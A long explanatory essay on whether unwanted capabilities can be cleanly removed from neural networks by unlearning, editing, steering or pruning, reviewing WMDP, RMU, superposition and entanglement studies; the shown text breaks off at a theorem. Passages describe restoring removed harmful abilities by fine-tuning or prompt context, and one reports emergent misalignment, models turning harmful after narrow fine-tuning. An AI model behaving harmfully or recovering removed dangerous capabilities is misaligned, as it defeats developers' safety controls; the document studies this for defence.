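# The Separability Assumption in Unlearning, Model Editing, Steering and Capability Removal

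## What the separability assumption is and which methods depend on it

Pruning, model editing, activation steering and machine unlearning are techniques for changing a trained neural network so that it loses one behavior, fact or capability and keeps the rest. All of them depend on separability, the degree to which a developer can remove one capability with little damage to the others. The separability assumption is the belief that real networks are separable enough for such removal to work.

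In the usual example, a developer wants a language model that learned biology from the open web to stop helping people build dangerous viruses but keep teaching students how cells divide. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sorted biological knowledge for this purpose. The model should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do, while recipes for bioweapons should be out of reach. Between these they placed expert-level virology and methods for reconstructing viruses, and they proposed removing this middle layer so that the recipes become useless. Their benchmark, WMDP, tests the middle layer and its counterparts in cybersecurity and chemistry with 4,157 multiple-choice questions.

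They then tried the removal on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept most of its college biology but lost most of its introductory virology along with the hazardous material. The loss could come from an imprecise method or from the way the network stores biology, and much of the research on removal is meant to determine which.

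### What is inside the network

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Zephyr has about seven billion of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Text enters the model as a sequence of vectors, one per word or piece of a word, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each vector separately. Each unit in an MLP responds to some pattern in the vector and adds an output proportional to the strength of its response. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

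*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every component, including attention heads and MLPs, adds its output to one shared running sum that later layers read from. Removing a component therefore changes the input to every later component.

The loss measures how badly a model's predictions miss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller dataset. Removal methods often use two such datasets, a forget set representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of ordinary biology, but did not use it because their method worked better when the two sets were dissimilar.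 With similar sets, the model tended to relearn what it had just lost.

### Four ways of changing it

Pruning sets selected parameters to zero. The researcher scores each parameter by how much it contributes to the unwanted behavior and spares those that matter for ordinary tasks. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned parameters that contributed to answering harmful requests, except those that scored high on a set of everyday instructions.

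Model editing changes a few parameters to alter one fact in the model's output, such as a country's capital. Facts about other countries should not change. Well-known editing methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, change weights in particular MLPs.

Steering changes a model's activations and leaves its parameters unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps: choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents it (often the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts), and adding that vector at certain layers while the model runs. The aim is to shift one trait, such as tone or truthfulness, without affecting the model's skills. Removing the vector immediately restores the original model.

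Unlearning usually means fine-tuning a model to degrade its performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which the resulting model must be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, WMDP measures only whether a capability has weakened, not whether it has been unlearned.

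### The five premises

Anyone who expects one of these methods to work cleanly is making five claims. To distinguish these claims, suppose a small network answers questions about locks, and its owner wants it to stop explaining how to pick locks but keep explaining how to repair them.

1. *People can tell the unwanted capability apart from the wanted ones.* This fails if burglar and locksmith both need the same paragraph about how pins sit in a cylinder. The owner can still draw a line somewhere, and the network can lose exactly what lies beyond it, for good and with no other damage. Locksmiths still go without an answer they need.

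2. *The network holds them in different structure.* Picking and repair may be easy to tell apart on paper and yet run through the same eight units. If repair happens to have a backup route elsewhere, zeroing those units does no harm. That is luck, though, and without the backup repair breaks as well.

3. *Researchers can find that structure.* Picking may have eight units to itself while the search method points to eight others, which merely react to the word "lock". Zeroing the right ones would have done the job.

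4. *Changing that structure leaves the rest alone.* The owner finds the right eight units, which hold nothing about repair. But they also add a small constant to the running sum on every question, and in training the later layers adapted to it. With the constant gone, repair answers come out garbled.

5. *What the change took away is gone and not merely hidden.* The eight units may be only the exit through which picking instructions reach the output, while the instructions themselves sit intact in earlier layers. Repair still works and questions about picking get no answer, until a few dozen training examples build a new exit.

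The premises are partly dependent on one another, because shared structure usually causes side effects. Not every method needs all five. Steering is not meant to remove anything, so the last premise hardly applies to it. Unlearning by fine-tuning can skip an explicit search, because the training procedure determines which parameters change. Editing methods that first try to locate where a fact is stored depend heavily on the third premise.

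The first premise also differs in kind from the others because it depends on a policy choice that no measurement of the network can settle. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also a wide range of chemistry knowledge.

### Reading a retain–forget curve

Almost every removal method has a strength setting, and turning it up removes more of the target but also damages more of the rest. The retain–forget trade-off is the amount of wanted performance lost for a given amount of forgetting. In an invented example, two networks each answer 70% of hazardous questions and 75% of ordinary biology questions correctly before removal.

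| Strength of removal | Hazardous questions right, both networks | Ordinary biology right, network A | Ordinary biology right, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Mild | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| Medium | 35% | 74% | 62% |
| Strong | 27% | 70% | 48% |

Comparing the networks requires holding the amount of forgetting fixed and reading across the row. When hazardous accuracy is down to 35%, network A has lost one point of ordinary biology and network B has lost thirteen. A is far more separable, though not perfectly so. Lowering its hazardous accuracy by the last eight points loses another four points of ordinary biology, so a developer might well stop at medium removal. Comparing different rows is misleading because the amount of forgetting differs. B under mild removal keeps slightly more ordinary biology than A under strong removal (71% versus 70%), but B still answers half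 the hazardous questions correctly.

This is why Orgad and colleagues treat separability as a property of the whole curve rather than of any single setting. In a separable network, harmful ability drops steeply before useful ability begins to suffer, whereas in an entangled one the two decline together. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) drew such curves for six small models that they had trained to differ in how much structure biology shares with everything else. At equal forgetting, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much collateral damage as the most entangled one under two unlearning methods. Under a third method the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.3, so the curve depends on the method as well as the network.

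*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter model that initially scored 79.2% on WMDP's biology questions and averaged 79.7% on a selection of MMLU subjects. RMU, an unlearning method that grew out of Li and colleagues' work, reduced these scores to 22.9% and 72.7%. Plain refusal training reduced them to 1.9% and 47.9%. The 1.9% is well below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, so it doesn't show that refusal training removed more knowledge than RMU.

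Capabilities within one network also differ in how separable they are. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 language tasks from a one-billion-parameter model, one at a time. For most tasks, removal moderately raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Trying to remove "language generation" raised perplexity from about 11 to about 51, yet the model still had 77.8% accuracy on the task. This is unsurprising because nearly everything a language model does involves generating language.

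### No side effects, or acceptable ones

The strong form of the assumption is that removal has no side effects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the goal of unlearning in this form: performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set "must remain unaffected". The weak form is only that the side effects are small enough to accept.

A formula from Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, makes the difference exact. They write editing and unlearning as one problem with two conditions. On inputs where the answer should change, the new output must come close to a target, which is the corrected fact for an edit and a neutral answer for unlearning. On every input x that should stay the same,

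d(p_new(x), p_old(x)) ≤ ε

Here p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the model's output probabilities before and after the change, d is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is the largest distance the developer will tolerate. The strong form sets ε to zero for everything outside the target, so a change in even one answer about yeast would refute it. In the weak form, ε depends on what the model is for.

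The list of inputs that matter also depends on who uses the model. Zephyr's loss of 1.5 points on MMLU would bother few users of a general assistant, but a virology department would see the same model as broken, because most of the damage was to virology, which an average over many subjects hides. Li and colleagues weighed similar tradeoffs when they chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also suggested giving approved researchers the original model and the public the reduced one, an arrangement that makes much larger side effects tolerable.

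The fifth premise also has a weak version. If outsiders can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, knowledge that is well hidden may be safe enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, so hidden knowledge is a risk.

Yoon and colleagues use a different standard, under which an unlearned model should match one retrained without the data to be forgotten. A model trained without the dangerous virology papers would probably also be worse at ordinary virology, since the papers cover both. Unlearning that fully met this standard could therefore have side effects that the strong form rules out.

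### Who relies on the assumption and who doubts it

The WMDP work relies on the weak form, as do many of the unlearning methods since tested on its questions. Orgad and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the weak form. They zeroed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, which sharply reduced its ability to comply with harmful requests and left most other skills largely intact. But the same technique could not remove factual knowledge cleanly, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The fourth premise therefore roughly held in that experiment, but the fifth did not.

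*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to build separability into the network. It moves hazardous knowledge into designated "experts", sub-networks that a developer can later delete. Deletion lowered WMDP scores by 9.5 to 48.4 points and changed general ability by a median of 0.6 points. This is good evidence that a network can be made separable, but it provides little evidence about whether networks not designed for it are separable.

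Several papers question the separability assumption. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) objects that some proponents simply assume they can target a dual-use topic (one with both harmful and beneficial uses) such as synthetic biology. It also argues that deleting all of high-school chemistry to be safe would remove too much. Kale and Harris (2026) paired harmful and benign uses of the same concept in *ConceptGuard* and found that four current unlearning methods separate them poorly. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that unlearning left in place.

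*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges defenses that try to protect a model's safety training by isolating particular directions in its weights. In five open models, Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions specific to safety. When they removed the candidate directions from a fine-tuning update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. This may be compatible with the pruning result, because Ponkshe and colleagues looked for broad directions across whole weight matrices, whereas Orgad and colleagues picked out individual weights. A network could well be separable at the level of individual weights but not along broad directions.

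Lee and colleagues propose leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model instead of removing it. They train the model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the developer withholds from the public. In their tests, the model refused more selectively when it retained more knowledge of the hazardous material.

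## Can the unwanted capability be told apart from the wanted ones?

Before searching a network for an unwanted capability, a developer has to decide what a network without it would look like. The standard answer in unlearning research comes from privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company should end up with the model it would have had if it had never trained on them.

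### The retrained model as the standard

Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and R everything else in D. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the whole range of possible results. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, unlearning succeeds if

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

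Here Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R alone. L is the probability distribution over the models each procedure can produce, Dist measures the distance between two distributions, and τ is the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical.

This definition doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrained model may answer questions about the deleted examples correctly, because it generalizes from similar ones. In that case the unlearned model should answer them correctly too.

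Yoon and colleagues draw a less comfortable consequence, which takes four steps:

1. Unlearning succeeds only if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained without F.
2. Training on F gave the model a useful skill that it would not have learned from R.
3. A test of that skill distinguishes models that have it from models that lack it.
4. A successfully unlearned model therefore lacks the skill.

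Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to unlearn the traces, the model must lose as much of that general improvement as a model retrained without the traces would lack, not just fail on the original problems. A method that preserves the improvement may be very useful, but they would call it suppression, editing or alignment.

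The conclusion follows from the steps, so rejecting it requires rejecting one of them. The first step is a choice of definition. The second is a factual claim about particular data, which is hard to check because testing it directly requires retraining the model. The claim will often be false. For example, a model trained on thousands of algebra textbooks would probably lose nothing if one were left out.

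Practical methods may also be unable to meet the standard. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data in different orders diverged within a few unlearning steps. It argues that a method that ignores training order cannot guarantee that its result will always match the retrained model.

### Removing a capability instead of a dataset

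A safety team wants a capability gone and doesn't care which documents taught it. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish this goal from the removal of particular examples, which they call "untraining." They reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal, in which the reference model has never seen any example of the unwanted behavior and the forget set is only a sample of those examples.

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a shape classifier whose forget set contains one star and two circles. The remaining data include many other circles but few stars. After untraining, the model gets the star wrong but still recognizes circles, whereas after unlearning it recognizes neither.

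Some evidence suggests that the topic of a forget set matters more than whether it contains the original documents. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), machine-written textbooks about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. Those textbooks were new, so the model had no earlier training on them to undo.

However, changing the reference model makes the problem worse. Removing every example of a behavior removes at least as much data as removing a forget set drawn from those examples, so at least as much useful skill is lost. A model trained without any virology will be worse at ordinary biology than one trained without a hundred virology papers. To keep those skills, the developer has to give up the comparison with retraining and specify directly what the model should and shouldn't be able to do. Yoon and colleagues accept this as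 a worthwhile goal and object only to calling it machine unlearning. For safety, the specification matters much more than the name, and some targets are much easier to specify than others.

### Four targets, from easy to hard

**A random birthday.** Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, generated random names and birth years and fine-tuned models on them. Success has an exact definition here. If Y is the correct year and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them should be zero:

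I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Inspecting the weights should not help anyone guess the year. Nothing else has to be removed, because no other fact bears on the answer. The first premise holds completely here, but few real targets are this isolated. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the world of the Harry Potter novels from a language model. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, the original model answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the altered one answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Whether this succeeded depends on the purpose. A publisher might only want the model to stop reproducing the text, in which case plot summaries can stay. Removing the whole universe would also mean removing what the model learned from reviews, fan pages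 and film coverage.

The boundary between unwanted and wanted capabilities is also unclear. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are personal photographs that include him. Preventing this might also mean removing other cartoon mice, which would be a small loss for most users.

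A developer might want a model that can neither write nor understand French. French documents are fairly easy to identify, so a model retrained without them is a meaningful standard of comparison. The retrained model would also lack some knowledge, such as local history that nobody has written about in English. It would still understand some French, because French shares much of its vocabulary with English and much of its grammar with Spanish. To stop the model from understanding any of a French headline, the developer would have to damage its English and Spanish too.

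Triantafillou and colleagues note that their definition requires a clear subset of the training data to be responsible for the capability. They give edge detection in images as a counterexample, because a model could learn it from almost any picture. An identifiable subset accounts for most of a model's French vocabulary, but not for its general ability to handle grammar.

In a dual-use science, even a single question can be hard to assign to the retain set or the forget set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question belongs in both sets, because botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon.

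Whether removal succeeds also depends partly on who is asking. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes a user who already has a dangerous recipe from another source and only needs help understanding one step. The same explanation might be harmless if given to anyone else. Hazardous steps also follow from ordinary chemistry and biology, so there is no natural place to stop removing knowledge. Li and colleagues draw the line at expert-level virology, which is one choice among many.

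### When the forget and retain sets overlap

Most unlearning benchmarks avoid these hard cases by using forget and retain sets that have little in common. *DUSK* (2025) makes the sets overlap, with some facts appearing in several documents and others in only one. A model that unlearns a document should lose the facts unique to it and keep the shared ones.

This rule requires no judgment about content, and it agrees with the retraining standard, because a retrained model would learn the shared facts from the other documents. It suits privacy and copyright requests better than safety, because a dangerous fact printed in two papers would remain in the model if only one of them were deleted.

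BLUR tests overlap by joining a question from the forget set to one from the retain set. One example asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and then for the name of a kingdom in a different fantasy series. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived unlearning, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts matching sequences of words. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, the score on the Harry Potter data was 0.31 when the retain question came alone and 0.14 when it followed a forget question. On WMDP the scores were 0.23 and 0.06.

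These drops probably overstate the damage. The comparison includes no score for the original model on the joined questions. In one example, that model also worded its answer to the harmless question quite differently when the question came second. But the unlearned model produced mostly nonsense symbols there and answered neither question.

A person can easily tell the two halves of a joined question apart, so the failure is evidence against the unlearning methods but little evidence about whether the subjects are separable. The same is true of a second test, in which Hu and colleagues replaced wrong answers in MMLU with terms common in the forget set. An algebra question, for instance, had the name of a viral enzyme as an option. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU but changed little for the other methods. The Botox question is a harder kind of overlap, and someone must decide what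 the answer should be before any benchmark can score it.

### Rebuilding a fact from what remains

Even a careful separation of permitted from forbidden knowledge fails if the permitted knowledge implies the forbidden knowledge. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictional person, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Deleting that fact achieves little if the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband.

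They define deep unlearning of a fact k by the condition

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, Rules)

K is the set of facts the model knew, U the set it has lost, and Ω everything that follows from the remaining facts by the given rules. To meet the condition, the model has to forget either the marriage or the father. Logic doesn't determine which, so the developer has another choice to make. Wu and colleagues built a knowledge base about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules about family relationships. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of deletions that would work.

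They then tested four unlearning methods on four models. The methods could remove the target fact itself without much damage, but they either left enough knowledge to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a solution that removes less knowledge, using two larger models' real knowledge of Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. Wang and colleagues searched each model for such chains of supporting facts and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the target facts, and the second added every supporting fact. The third added only a "minimum cut", the set of facts that breaks every chain they found with the least loss. They counted a fact as a greater loss if the model was more confident of it.

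The table gives their results for one unlearning method, a version of negative preference optimization that also trains on a retain set. "Chains weakened" runs from 0 for no change to 1 for complete disruption. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts in the forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: chains weakened | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers kept |
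|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the effect of full removal and changed only about six percentage points more of the nearby answers than removing the targets alone. The trade-off was much worse on Gemma. MMLU scores moved by less than two points in every case, but on Gemma the damage extended beyond neighboring facts. Its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 81.4% to 77.8% after unlearning the targets alone, to 74.4% with the minimum cut, and to 66.2% with every supporting fact in the forget set. However, the targets were unusually difficult because Wang and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains.

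The Qwen results are fairly good evidence that connected facts can be separated with moderate side effects, at least when someone can map the connections. Even here the mapping was incomplete, and the method worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakened chains across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A science is much harder to map than a family tree. Nobody can list every route from ordinary chemistry to a dangerous compound, so a developer cannot know which facts to remove.

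### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Language models can learn a new concept from a description in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning, so users can also put removed knowledge back themselves. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning".

In their example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly but keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", which the model needs for other purposes. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence and ask questions about tigers. The argument applies equally to a model that never encountered tigers in training, because it doesn't depend on any trace of the concept remaining in the weights.

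*UnUnlearning* argues its point without an experiment, and the argument is weaker the more the user has to supply. Someone who can define a tiger already knows what one is and gains little. The concern is greater when the model can work out a long and dangerous answer from a short description. A model can also combine the prompt with knowledge it has retained. In an example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a model is retrained without one person's records. If a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model may still infer their health status from what it learned about similar people.

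Existing unlearning methods are often cruder than the perfect removal in this argument, which can make them harder to get around. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading methods often leave a model unable to use a removed fact even when the prompt contains the correct answer, and it introduces variants that restore this ability. The variants are an improvement for privacy, because a model that had never seen the fact could still read it in the prompt, but the original defect may be useful protection when the goal is safety.

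Developers can also add such protection on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a model trained on filtered data resisted prompt-based attacks better after further training with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's activations on harmful material.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs even if unlearning works perfectly. Unlike a one-time change to the weights, a filter can take the context of a request into account. But it also has to detect hazardous material to block it, and its designers still have to decide how to handle the question about Botox.

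## How shared internal structure makes removal costly

A network may use the same internal structure for what a developer wants to remove and for things worth keeping. Entanglement is the degree of this sharing. It is easy to confuse with localization, which concerns where in the network the knowledge sits.

In the lock example, picking might depend on a thousand units scattered through every layer, none of which contributes to repair. That knowledge is spread out but not shared, so deleting all thousand units would leave repair intact. If picking and repair instead share eight units in one layer, those units may be easy to find, but deleting them to remove picking would also remove them from repair.

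### Features as overlapping directions

The best-known account of why unrelated things would share structure comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "mentions a dog", as a direction in the space of activations. If several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

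x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where w₁ and w₂ are the features' directions, each of length 1. A later layer can read off a feature's strength by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. If all the directions are at right angles, every reading is exact.

A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because the presence of one feature slightly changes the readings for all the features that overlap with it. Interference is tolerable when each feature is absent from most inputs, since few features are then present at once and the network can filter out small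 false readings.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

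Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated features as a sign of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why such neurons are weak evidence. The directions of two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though their directions don't overlap. Removing one feature's direction would leave the other feature intact, but deleting a neuron would damage both, so whether the features seem separable depends on the removal method.

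### What overlap costs when removing or adding a direction

Let the unit vectors u and v be the directions of an unwanted and a wanted feature, respectively. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, so c is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Suppose only the wanted feature is present, with strength 1. The activation vector is then v, and the reading along v is 1.

Removing u means subtracting whatever part of the vector lies along it, which leaves v − cu. The new reading along v is

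v · (v − cu) = 1 − c²

The wanted feature has lost 1% of its strength if c is 0.1, and 25% if c is 0.5.

Steering adds a direction instead. If someone adds 10u, the reading along v becomes

v · (v + 10u) = 1 + 10c

At c = 0.1, the reading shifts by 1.0, as much as the wanted feature contributes. If that feature had been absent, the later layers would respond as if it were fully present.

| Cosine c between the features | Loss in v when u is removed | Shift in v when 10u is added |
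|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.0 |

The top row is typical of random directions, which have a mean c² of 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions. When a network has many more features than dimensions, arranging the directions carefully can barely lower this mean. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the sum of c² over all ordered pairs of d directions in m dimensions. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average c² is therefore at least 0.00099.

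A wanted feature therefore loses about 0.1% from crowding alone for each direction removed. These losses can add up, because a subject like virology presumably takes many directions. If 100 random directions were removed, every other feature would lose about 10% on average. But a closely related feature, at c = 0.5, loses more than that when just one direction is removed, so the main danger is to knowledge that resembles the target.

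Whether related features lie close together depends on how the network was trained. In toy models, features that often occur together sometimes end up with similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. Features that rarely occur together may share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues show that this causes almost no error in the running network, since the readings go wrong only when both features are present. But it is the worst possible case for removing one of them, because c is −1, so c² is 1, and removing either feature destroys the other.

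Suppose the unwanted feature has direction u, the wanted one has direction v, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. A developer could spare v by removing only the part of u perpendicular to it. The wanted feature's reading then stays the same, but a fraction c² of the unwanted feature's reading survives. At c = 0.5, the developer can either remove all of u and lose 25% of the wanted feature's reading, or remove only the perpendicular part and leave 25% of the unwanted feature's reading.

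This assumes that later layers read the wanted feature along v. They might instead read it along a slightly tilted direction at right angles to u, and then removing or adding u would not affect it. In a crowded network, though, no reading direction can be at right angles to every other feature. The cosine between u and v is therefore a useful but inexact indicator of damage.

Fine-tuning can also add a direction unintentionally. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because strengthening the feature the task requires also strengthens harmful features with similar directions. Shi and colleagues report that measurements in five models fit this explanation. In one of them, Gemma-2 2B, dropping the half of the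 training data closest to toxic features cut misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, while dropping the same number of examples at random reduced them less.

Some features in trained models can be separated fairly cleanly. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment called SHIFT, in which a classifier predicted people's professions from a language model's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the classifier's training data, so the classifier relied on gender. The researchers decomposed the activations into features, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with one small model and from 18.2% to 50.0% with a larger one. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Separation was harder in models of brain-wave recordings, where researchers in some cases couldn't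 suppress the signs of age without also suppressing the signs of disease.

### Comparing more and less entangled models

Testing whether entanglement causes damage requires a way to measure it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score based on the vectors that an image classifier computes just before its final layer:

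ES = (S_R + S_F) / (½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_F − μ)²])

S_R and S_F are the average squared distances of the retain and forget vectors from their own means, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the vectors. The score is high when both sets are widely scattered and their means are close together. For example, in one dimension, if the retain vectors are at 1 and 3 and the forget vectors are at 7 and 9, the score is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the forget vectors move to 3 and 5, the score rises to 2.

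Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the highly entangled ones. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forget set did especially badly, perhaps because the wrong labels spread to similar images in the retain set. However, the forget sets contained different images, chosen by their distance from the center of the data, so they may have differed in other ways that affect difficulty, such as how much the model had memorized them. Zhao and colleagues found that memorization also makes unlearning harder.

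Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changing the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. They used selective gradient masking for a different share of each model's training steps (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). This method channels what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved set of parameters.

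To check that this changed entanglement, they compared each model's final-layer vectors for biology with those for unrelated subjects. They used a version of Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the means of two groups after a transformation that also captures differences in their shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one group would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions. By all three measures, more masking produced less entanglement. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to a smooth scale.

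The comparison between unrelated subjects and subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, served as a control. The masking procedure treated both groups the same, so they should not have diverged. They did, but a quarter to a third as much as biology and the unrelated subjects did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabeled biology.

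They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent; RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on biology text; and weight divergence regularization, which pushes the parameters away from their original values while training on the retain set. The table compares the ordinarily trained model, the most entangled of the six, with the least entangled ones. All the comparisons are made at the same level of forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

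| Unlearning method | Extra damage to unrelated subjects in the most entangled model | Extra damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same direction, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

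The results are clearest for gradient ascent, where the models fall into the same two clusters as on the entanglement measures. They are less clear for RMU, where the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled models, although the measures place it with the entangled ones. RMU also did about a hundred times less damage than weight divergence regularization, so its fourfold difference is between two very small amounts of damage. This may also explain why the neighboring subjects, which a developer would worry about most, showed no order. None of the methods used retain data to protect those subjects.

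Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention altered the training procedure, which may have changed more than entanglement, most obviously localization. The masking reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology, so the less entangled models probably also stored biology more compactly. The unlearning methods received no information about these reserved parts, but the compact storage could still have made their updates more effective. The entanglement measures also cover only the final layer, while networks can share structure in any layer. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage, because the effect was large under two of the three methods and no earlier experiment had varied the model while holding everything else fixed.

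### A lower bound on the damage

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, even a better method could not avoid the damage caused by entanglement. The theorem applies to removing a concept such as "horse" from text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

Every prompt produces an activation vector at a chosen layer and step. A concept's region consists of the vectors from all prompts whose pictures show that concept. After enlarging every region by a small radius, Wang and colleagues define the entanglement coefficient κ as the share of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover. The theorem is

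γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

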